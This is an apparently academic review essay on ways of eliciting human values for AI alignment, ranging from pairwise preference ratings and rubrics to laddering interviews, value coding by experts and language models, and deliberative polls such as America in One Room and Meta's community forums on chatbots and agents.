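Recovering people's reasons depends on asking them to make the right comparisons. A researcher can ask for only a few of the infinitely many possible comparisons, so Edelman and colleagues think that choosing which ones to ask for requires a theory of value.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), from a project at Meta, starts with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the replies offered are secular, ratings won't reveal this difference, however many are collected.

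The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday question, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to differ in values. The study focused on two contrasts that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but the 21 language models tested did not. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, matching only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards survival.

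The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They had GPT-4o play a rater with a fixed value, such as one who always picks the more traditional answer, and trained models on its choices. When the rater chose from ordinary sets of answers, the trained models did little better than chance against the originals at expressing that value. With more varied sets, they won about 70–90% of the time after fine-tuning. The questions and the rater were the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answer sets. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons between trained and original models, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would like the results.

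The researchers got the varied answers by telling a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Edelman and colleagues are right that what a developer can learn depends on what the developer offers, and the researchers needed a map of values to discover that anything was missing. But the prompt that fixed this was one vague sentence that named no particular value. A theory of value might only need to be a rough idea of how people differ, which is much less than an account of attentional policies.

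Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in those five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly. The median participant made 67 comparisons, which is enough to begin estimating what that person wants.

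### Asking for reasons as well

A simpler method is to ask people why they chose an answer. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons. One rater liked a reply because it gave measured advice and recognised that each child develops at their own pace, reasons that could also appear on a values card.

Explanations are not very expensive to collect. *DesignPref* (2025) asked 13 designers to explain their choices between interface designs that had split their colleagues almost evenly. Each designer spent about three hours, and together they wrote 1,378 explanations. Each explanation took less than two minutes and cost roughly 44 cents at the study's pay rate. Most of the explanations were about things like layout and colour, and explaining a moral judgement would probably take longer.

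OpenAI tried to turn such reasons into policy in *Collective alignment* (2025), the study that supplied the rankings and criteria for CoVal. Participants ranked answers and explained their rankings in writing. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of public support for the Spec, because the model that ranked the answers had learned from data about human preferences.

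The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. In one approach, a model suggested amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the amendments matched what they meant, and it acknowledges that only asking them would have settled that question.

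Ratings on separate criteria are easier to use than free text. In CoVal, the criteria predicted the crowd's overall ordering of new answers better than they predicted one person's choices, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. The short version of the criteria did as well as the full one. Hitzig and colleagues also show how criteria let people challenge a score. When a parent asked for help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay to a child, one version of GPT-5 outscored another partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. A critic who thinks a chatbot shouldn't press this on parents can delete the criterion and see whether the ranking changes, which isn't possible with a preference recorded without criteria.

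Criteria alone don't always determine which answer is better, because a rater still has to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One answer sets out two options with their costs, and the other briefly recommends one. Each answer meets two of the four criteria, so a rater could prefer either, depending on how they weigh the criteria.

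Pan and colleagues also examined a dataset in which people had rated answers on separate criteria as well as overall. They looked at comparisons where one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used a rater's own criterion scores, the rater rated that answer lower overall only 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of other raters' criterion scores instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. So criteria can account very well for a person's choices when none of them favors the other answer, but only if that person did the scoring. Some of the consistency may be artificial, since a rater who has already decided that one answer is better might score it higher on every criterion.

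### How far raters agree, with others and with themselves

Agreement between raters is often low when the question involves more than quality. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle emotional conversations, three raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 between pairs of raters. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that it can also reflect ambiguous wording or different values.

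The treatment of ties can change how much raters appear to disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), raters comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners in 10% of cases. In the remaining cases, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. Forcing everyone to pick a winner would have hidden the difference between these two kinds of disagreement.

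When people contradict their own earlier choices, the disagreement is harder to explain as a difference in values. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days to judge 75 of the same pairs. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. The sample is small, but it makes the 72.8% accuracy of the researchers' model look better, because the model predicted strangers' clear preferences about as well as people's earlier answers predicted their own later ones.

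Participants' answers were more stable in the larger kidney study. Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons across three to five sessions, and the 404 participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. This roughly fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which close scores should produce mixed choices.

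Ghafouri and colleagues give more troubling examples, though theirs come from scores out of 100 rather than pairwise choices. One person in the PRISM dataset gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three routine chatbot greetings in reply to "Hello". Those scores are unlikely to reflect any preference. Across the dataset, when the same person scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases.

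Such inconsistency may not average out over many raters, because it didn't look random in a second dataset. When people judged how harmful various requests were, the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistent raters may each be answering a different question. One person might take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a repeat test.

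Comparisons have the advantage that researchers can measure all this easily. Showing someone the same pair again takes moments, whereas repeating an interview takes another 15 minutes, and then someone has to decide whether the two cards match.

Repeated choices can't show why a person changed. In the kidney study, the half of participants with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what they thought mattered. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues had up to 300 choices from each person and still couldn't tell which explanation was right. They conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

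## Values as something interpreted from interviews

Asking people for their reasons works only if they can give them, and qualitative researchers doubt that people usually can. These researchers think people rarely state their values but reveal them in how they describe their lives and explain their decisions, so someone else has to interpret what they say.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* explains this by citing anthropologists who argue that moral values often stay unspoken until a person faces uncertainty or conflict, and that the situation then helps form those values as well as reveal them. A woman may be unable to say how much loyalty matters to her until her brother asks her to lie for him. A researcher would therefore learn more from her choice and how she justifies it than from a list of values she wrote beforehand.

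Interpreting interviews might also reveal values that people don't attend to when they choose. An honest woman filling in her tax return may attend only to the arithmetic and the deadline. But someone reading an hour-long interview with her about money might infer her honesty from the fact that it never occurred to her to hide any.

### Laddering

Market researchers use an interview technique called laddering, in which the interviewer asks repeatedly why something matters, moving from concrete features to values. According to *Laddering* in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, the technique came from Dennis Hinkle's 1965 psychology dissertation, which described it as a way to find a person's most abstract ways of judging things. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) sets out how to use it to study consumers.

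The interviewer begins with a difference between products that the person notices, for instance by naming three brands and asking how two of them are alike and unlike the third. Then the interviewer asks which side of the difference the person prefers, why that matters, and why that reason matters in turn. A woman in a study of salty snacks gave this ladder:

1. She prefers flavoured chips.
2. They have a strong taste.
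3. The strong taste makes her eat less.
4. Eating less keeps her from getting fat.
5. She has a better figure.
6. A better figure gives her self-esteem.

Reynolds and Gutman class the first two steps as attributes of the product, the next three as consequences and the last as a value.

People often struggle to get from a choice to the value behind it. One buyer of wine coolers chose the 12-ounce bottle "out of habit", so the interviewer asked why they wouldn't buy the 16-ounce one. The buyer said it would get warm before they could finish it, and that they hated wasting money because they were in charge of the family budget. The summary ladder ends in responsibility to family. This is more informative than "habit" and may be right, but it shows only that the buyer can justify the habit this way. The habit may have started for another reason.

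A typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes. About a quarter of people can't produce more than one ladder.

### From ladders to a map

To combine the interviews, researchers first give similar answers the same code. In Reynolds and Gutman's worked example, which uses 67 hypothetical ladders about wine coolers, "not too tired", "not too drunk" and "don't say dumb things" all become "avoid negatives of alcohol". The researchers then count how often each code leads to another, directly or through other codes. They draw the links that people mentioned at least a minimum number of times, usually three to five in a sample of 50 to 60 people. The result is a hierarchical value map, with attributes at the bottom and values at the top.

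The example map shows a path from carbonation to refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward, impressing others and finally belonging, but none of the 67 ladders runs from carbonation to belonging. The path can look like a typical drinker's reasoning because each of its links appears in at least ten ladders. The ladders that began with carbonation and reached a value all ended in accomplishment or self-esteem. The link from impressing others to belonging came from ladders that began elsewhere, some with crispness, and joined the carbonation path partway up. Reynolds and Gutman warn about this artefact, using crispness as their example. Because the map describes a group, it would be a mistake to read any one person's motives from it.

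Laddering and the attentional interview go in opposite directions. If a participant says "freedom", Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot asks what they look for when choosing by it. A laddering interviewer starts with what the person looks for and keeps asking why until the person gives a word like "freedom". The diner who wants a restaurant that allows intimacy with an old friend considers that intimacy part of being a good friend, so the attentional interview would record the search for intimacy and stop. A laddering interviewer would ask why intimacy matters and might end with "belonging". That word makes the diner easy to compare with wine drinkers, but Klingefjord and colleagues find such one-word values too vague to guide a chatbot.

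### Does laddering force a hierarchy on people?

In a laddering interview, the interviewer always asks for a further reason, so the answers can only move up the ladder. Van Rekom and Wierenga argue in *Means-End Relations* (2002) that the resulting hierarchy might come from the questions rather than the person. A student who says that personal development makes them feel fine never gets the chance to add that feeling fine helps them develop.

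To test this, they interviewed 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and took the 11 goals that came up most often as ends. They then asked 136 students, for every pair of goals, whether each was a means to the other. In a strict hierarchy, a student who calls one goal a means to another should deny that the second is a means to the first. Instead, for the average student, accepting a link in one direction multiplied the odds of accepting the reverse by about 3.3, after adjusting for how readily each student linked each goal. However, 36% of students leaned towards one-way links. A second study, with 146 employees of a software company, also found a tendency towards two-way links.

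A goal's height on the map was also almost uncorrelated with its importance to the students (−0.09). The number of links it had with other goals correlated much more strongly with importance (0.74). Both figures are rough because there were only 11 goals.

The choice of goals probably made the hierarchy look weaker than it is. The student survey used the goals people most often named as ends, and the software study used goals from the upper half of its map. Feeling fine and being motivated could easily support each other, but few people would say that self-esteem is a means to getting a flavoured chip. The results therefore cast much more doubt on the order of steps near the top of a ladder than on the order near the bottom.

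Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, reviewed studies that disagreed about the hierarchy and concluded that the conflict appears to come from violations of laddering's assumptions. They distinguish "soft" laddering, a fairly free conversation with a trained interviewer, from "hard" laddering, which is more structured and often uses a form. McDonald, Thyne and McMorland (2008), in *Means-end theory in tourism research*, say that the two versions rest on different assumptions about what a value is.

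The reply has some force, because agreeing to a link on a form is easier than volunteering a reason. But Reynolds helped develop the method, and an interviewer who asks only upward questions can't find out whether people also reason downward. Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering for finding out which ideas a person connects, including motives the person had never put into words, but they would stop treating the connections as one-way, which seems right.

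Two-way links are less of a problem for the attentional method, because a values card is a flat list and its definition excludes only criteria that are *merely* a means. The diner can look for intimacy both because it is part of friendship and because it makes for a better evening.

### Coding interviews with Schwartz's values

In laddering, researchers build their codes from people's answers. They can also start from a fixed list, such as the widely used one in Schwartz's theory of basic values. Its ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Each covers several narrower values. Security, for instance, includes family security and social order.

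Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as security and conformity tend to go together, while opposite values tend to conflict because pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Someone who wants safety above all will find it hard to seek novelty as well. According to the theory, people everywhere recognise all ten values and differ mainly in how they rank them.

An interview coder reads the transcript and judges which values matter most to the speaker, whether or not the speaker named them, whereas a questionnaire gets the ranking by asking about each value. Suppose a father talks at length about paying for his daughter's tutors. A coder might choose achievement if he seems proud of her marks, security if he seems afraid that she won't find a job, or benevolence because he is giving something up for her. An attentional interviewer would ask him what he looks for in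 a tutor and let him correct the result. The coder has only the transcript, but can compare him with other speakers on the same scale.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* rejects such lists, arguing that values lose much of their meaning outside the situations in which people express them. But narrative profiles are much harder to compare, which makes it harder to tell whether two interpreters agree.

### How far coders agree

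When readers choose from a fixed list of values, researchers can measure how much they agree. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, their anxieties and the social issues facing their families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently read the translated transcripts and marked the most prominent of 58 specific values, which the researchers then grouped under Schwartz's ten broader ones. A majority vote determined the top three values for each interview.

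The experts did not agree very well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.389. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. When Kostina and colleagues compared each expert's top three values with the combined judgment of the others, the overlap averaged 58%. Picking three of the ten values at random would give about 30%.

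Kostina and colleagues consider the disagreement useful because experts who discuss it can notice their own biases. That makes sense for a team that discusses the interviews together. The disagreement is more of a concern if a single expert's judgment goes into someone's profile, since another expert would quite often have chosen differently.

In *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006) suggest that researchers show their results to the people they interviewed and have colleagues audit their coding. The 2024 trial included the first check by letting participants revise their cards. Auditing would be harder to add because a second interviewer or coder would have to work from the same conversation without seeing the first card.

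### Language models as coders

Kostina and colleagues gave the same transcripts to four language models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3, matched 57% of the experts' top three values, almost the same as a typical expert. Llama matched 52% and Mistral 50%. The smallest, a version of DeepSeek, matched 25%, which is worse than picking at random. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

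The models did worse at ordering the values. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, Qwen3 scored 37 and the experts 52. Telling the models to start from the 58 narrower values, as the experts did, didn't help. On the first measure, a majority vote of three models scored about 10 percentage points higher than the average single model. But DeepSeek lowered that average, and the vote did about as well as Qwen3 alone.

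Qwen3 was also fairly consistent, with an alpha of 0.548 across different prompts. Both Qwen3 and Llama varied less across prompts than the experts did among themselves, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The values on which a model's answers varied were only a moderate match for those on which the experts disagreed, so a developer couldn't rely on this variation to show which interviews need a human reader.

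All four models chose security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues don't settle whether the models found something the experts missed or were biased by their training. The interviews asked about anxieties and family problems, so worries about money and health probably came up in most of them. The experts may have treated such worries as part of everyone's life, while the models counted each one as evidence of a value. The study judged the models only against the experts, so it can't show which reading the interviewees would have recognised.

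If the models are biased toward "security", it could take one of the three places in a person's profile without warrant and push out another value. An assistant that relied on the profile might then give cautious advice to a person who wanted adventure. A majority vote wouldn't fix an error that all the models share.

### What people leave out

Human and automated coders can work only with what people mention, and people leave out a great deal. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a decision. The students then saw a long list of possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched these to the entries on their own lists. Ticked objectives without a match were ones the students recognised as relevant but hadn't thought of.

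In all three experiments, the students had failed to think of slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked. In the first, 62 students thought of an average of 6.0 objectives for choosing a business school and recognised another 7.6, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. In the second, 63 students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. More than a third had missed the one they ranked first.

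More time to think didn't solve the problem. In the third experiment, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to work on their lists, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still thought of only 6.8 objectives and recognised 7.9 more. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and their own 7.4. They rated a decoy that nobody had mentioned 2.9, so they weren't just rating everything highly.

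Some of the missed objectives may be constructed preferences. A student who had never thought about a school's alumni network might start to care about it after seeing it in a list. Bond and colleagues also chose not to separate means from ends, and many of their objectives were things like pay and useful contacts. So the experiments don't show how many constitutive attentional policies people forget.

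Even a complete and accurate answer to an open question about attention could be an incomplete account of someone's values. Suppose a student chose a school without once considering how far it was from her parents, and later says that the distance was one of the most important things. An accurate list of what she attended to would leave out something she values.

### Which prompts help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked people why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. 49% said they had thought too narrowly, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers then had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. These first lists had 6.4 objectives on average. The students then got a second chance to list objectives, with one of six prompts.

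| Prompt at the second attempt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that people usually list fewer than half, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

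The warning made most of the difference. Students listed more objectives when asked for more, which is slightly suspicious, since what a person cares about shouldn't depend on the number requested. But they rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so they probably weren't padding their lists.

Seeing examples seems to have made people miss more objectives. In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own list later recognised 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples may have kept them thinking about similar objectives. Hitzig and colleagues had the same worry about CoVal's ready-made criteria.

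The 2024 interviewer did better than a single open question because it asked follow-up questions. But these explored one value in depth, and the interviewer stopped once it had enough for a card. The card may therefore describe that value quite well but leave out others that matter as much to the participant. The interviewer could have told participants that people usually miss half of what matters to them and asked what else they would consider, though this would have lengthened the interview.

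Other people's answers can also serve as reminders. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new software company owned by Seagate, a maker of disc drives. Together they named 39 objectives, but each named only 14 on average, and only one named more than half. When they saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. However, these were aims for a company rather than a person, and an executive might hesitate to reject a colleague's suggestion in front of the group.

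## Values as judgements formed through information and discussion

Keeney's executives may not have wanted some of the aims they endorsed until they saw them on the list. Psychologists who study decisions think people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. If so, researchers can't avoid influencing the answer, and advocates of informed discussion conclude that researchers should at least influence it well.

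### Preferences formed while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes an experiment he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets. The safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot offered two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet gains 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose the two about equally often. They later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

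Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money, and don't adjust it enough for the odds. People who are choosing give the odds more weight. Schkade and Johnson later used software to record what people looked at during such tasks. People whose choices and prices conflicted spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. This complicates the attentional view, because what people attend to can depend on the question as well as on what they value.

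How people are asked can also affect whether they appear to put lives before money. In a study of two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

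The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the gambling results. They considered 13 possible flaws, including the chance that participants behave oddly around psychologists, but the conflicts persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the conflicts only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in an interview about abortion.

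People seem to have some values before anyone asks about them. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) discusses a study in which people judged how serious a loss to society various deaths were. One group compared each death with a loss of $1 million and another with a loss of $10,000. Both groups rated a death caused by alcohol at about 0.9 times the standard, which makes it worth roughly $900,000 to one group and $9,000 to the other. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94. People seem to have had a stable sense of which deaths were worse, but not of what a death was worth in dollars.

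### Should researchers build preferences deliberately?

Gregory and colleagues argue that if the way researchers ask about values shapes the answers, they should choose it with care, and act more like architects building a value that people can defend than archaeologists uncovering one. They propose that small groups of affected people list everything that matters to them about a decision, such as dead fish on a beach or lost fishing jobs. Experts then estimate what would happen, and the groups say how much each consequence counts. An analyst checks their answers for consistency. If someone says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst asks whether A really matters eight times as much as C.

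*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes a trial of a similar procedure with members of the West German public, who discussed long-term energy policy in two forums. Their formal weights conflicted substantially with their intuitive judgements, but they were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so. This shows that ordinary people can carry out the procedure, but not that they ended up closer to what they had valued all along.

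The argument for building preferences deliberately rests on the premise that every method influences the answer, but it also needs a way to judge which methods are better without looking at the answers they produce. Accurate facts and enough time are easy to defend, but they matter even if preferences aren't constructed, because a person with fixed values can still choose badly on false information. The choice of which experts to invite is more contestable. Two equally defensible procedures might also lead the same person to different answers, and then we couldn't learn from either answer what she valued beforehand.

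Slovic seems to accept this, writing that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". That is a reasonable standard for making a decision, but it is much less helpful to a developer who wants to know what a particular person values.

Helping people form their values also risks dominating them. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who pointed out that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create the preference that the doctor will later treat as consent. MacLean thought that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for how.

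### How a deliberative poll works

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented, is a detailed attempt to supply such rules for groups. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss the issue. The full version has seven parts:

1. A polling organisation recruits a random sample that resembles the population.
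2. Participants answer a survey before they see any materials.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with one another has checked it for balance and accuracy.
4. They discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. A moderator tries to cover the arguments on both sides and gives no hint of a personal view.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views.
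6. Participants answer the first survey's questions again, in confidence. They never vote by show of hands, and no group has to reach agreement.
7. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussion.

Gregory and colleagues would object to the briefing. They thought it impractical to make everyone an expert, because most people don't learn technical information well, so they left the facts to specialists. Deliberative pollsters give everyone the facts and expect much of the change in opinion to come from discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

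### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and 523 of them completed the final survey. Another 844 people formed the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10, and Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. These are some of the largest changes:

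| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

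On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together than they did in the control group, or ended up on the same side. The control group hardly changed. People who began at 0 or 10 could only move inwards, so some would moderate by chance, but they moved more than controls who began at the same extremes. The parties converged significantly on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

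These changes are very large for one weekend, and the moderators or the briefing may have influenced them. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests there was little obvious bias, though people may not notice a moderator who spends longer on one side's better arguments. The briefing's effect is harder to assess because every group received the same one. Measuring it would require giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Ideally, outsiders would run that test, because Fishkin is an author of the main papers on the event and an article in Democracy Journal describes the method as "more or less owned and operated" by him.

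The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion can make people more extreme. If most members of a group lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side, and they may also shift to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the balanced briefing supplies the missing arguments, and the confidential survey reduces the pressure to conform. They cite the parties' convergence as evidence.

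But two parties can converge while the group as a whole moves away from the middle. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
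| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

The participants leaned slightly liberal on all five issues. They moved further in that direction on four of them and in the other direction on the economy. This is roughly what Sunstein would predict, but the liberal arguments on those four issues may also have been better. One way to separate these explanations would be to check whether the small groups that started out more liberal also moved further left.

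The participants were also partly self-selected. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, 2,741 people eligible to attend completed the first questionnaire, and the organisers drew the delegates from those willing to go. Fewer than one in five of them attended. Those who did were better educated than the control group and about a third of a point more liberal on the overall policy score, a gap slightly larger than the change in that score during the weekend (0.27).

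The organisers' best answer is that the two groups began with almost identical opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them, such as whether those people "have good reasons". They also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. So the participants don't seem to have been unusually open-minded. But being willing to spend a weekend discussing trade policy with strangers is fairly unusual, and it may well affect how much discussion changes a person.

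### How long the changes lasted

Most of the change was gone ten months later. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group over the whole period, the effect on policy views disappeared. Warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

The organisers say this doesn't undermine the poll's purpose, which is to find out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. That is a good reply if a government wants advice on a decision it has to make that month, but it is less convincing if a developer wants to train a chatbot on the results, because the chatbot will be talking to people who have returned to their old opinions. A developer who followed the September answers would have to explain why a view someone held for a few weeks represents them better than the one they held before and after.

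One difference remained shortly before the 2020 election, when participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points and the control group favoured him by 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. Part of the gap must reflect the participants' more liberal starting point, although a difference persisted among people with middling policy scores after the researchers adjusted for this. In their analysis, the change in policy views over the weekend accounts for only about two percentage points of extra support for Biden. Discussion may have made people more engaged without permanently changing what they wanted.

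### Public forums on AI

In October 2023, Stanford and Meta used the same method to ask how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 controls. Participants met by video and considered 38 proposals.

The organisers handled self-selection better than in Dallas by choosing controls from people who had also said they were interested in taking part. But only about 9% of the people who took the first survey joined the discussions.

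Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't volunteered to talk and intervening if someone was uncivil. These are sensible ways to try to stop a few people from doing most of the talking. But a confident speaker can still persuade more people in two minutes than a hesitant one, and the group may ignore someone who was prompted to speak.

On some questions, discussion moved opinion in different directions in different countries. Support for making chatbots humanlike rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell slightly in Germany. People also became more willing to give an opinion. For example, the share of Americans who didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to its role fell from 24% to 13%. One would expect this if people were forming their opinions during the discussion.

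More recent forums have covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

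Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but preferred agents to learn about it by asking them instead of inferring it from their location or language. So the public, or at least this sample of it, may care how companies elicit its values. These findings describe participants' views after discussion, but don't show how much the discussion shaped them.

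### Facts, policies and values

Discussion can change a person's factual beliefs and policy preferences without changing their values. Suppose a man opposes letting chatbots use his past conversations because he thinks strangers will be able to read them. If he learns that they can't, he may drop his objection while caring about privacy as much as before.

Good evidence shows that factual beliefs change, though less than the phrase "informed discussion" suggests. In the 2023 forum, the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from about 40% to 60%, the largest gain on any question in any country. In the United States, the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 20% to 24%. This is consistent with Gregory and colleagues' account. Knowledge gains mostly coincided with fewer "don't know" answers, so participants seem to have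 learned new facts more than they corrected false beliefs.

Policy preferences change too, as the Dallas figures show. The reasons people gave suggest that many of these changes came from new beliefs about consequences. Democrats whose support for the $15 minimum wage fell worried that a single national figure ignored local differences. They could worry about this and still care about low-paid workers as much as before. On immigration, many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose situations came up in the discussions. A Republican who heard such a story may have learned a fact, or may have started to attend to something they hadn't previously considered in making the choice. Klingefjord and colleagues would count the second as a possible change of value, but a rating from 0 to 10 can't reveal it.

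The best clue about values comes from two proposals in the 2023 forum that differed mainly in whether users would be informed. After discussion, between 15% and 24% of participants, depending on the country, supported making chatbots as humanlike as possible even if the user wasn't informed, compared with between 52% and 63% if the user was. Participants evidently cared about not being deceived. They had cared before the discussion too, but the gap in support between the two proposals grew in all four countries. Discussion may have helped people apply a value they already had, or they may have come to see informing the user as the main issue because the proposals kept mentioning it.

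Discussion didn't make everyone's views consistent. After it, 78% of participants in Brazil favoured limiting chatbots to friendly, non-romantic companionship, and 64% favoured letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, so at least 42% supported both. Before the discussion, the minimum overlap was 38%. The two positions can be reconciled, for instance by letting users try to start a romance and training the chatbot to decline, but it seems unlikely that so many people had this in mind.

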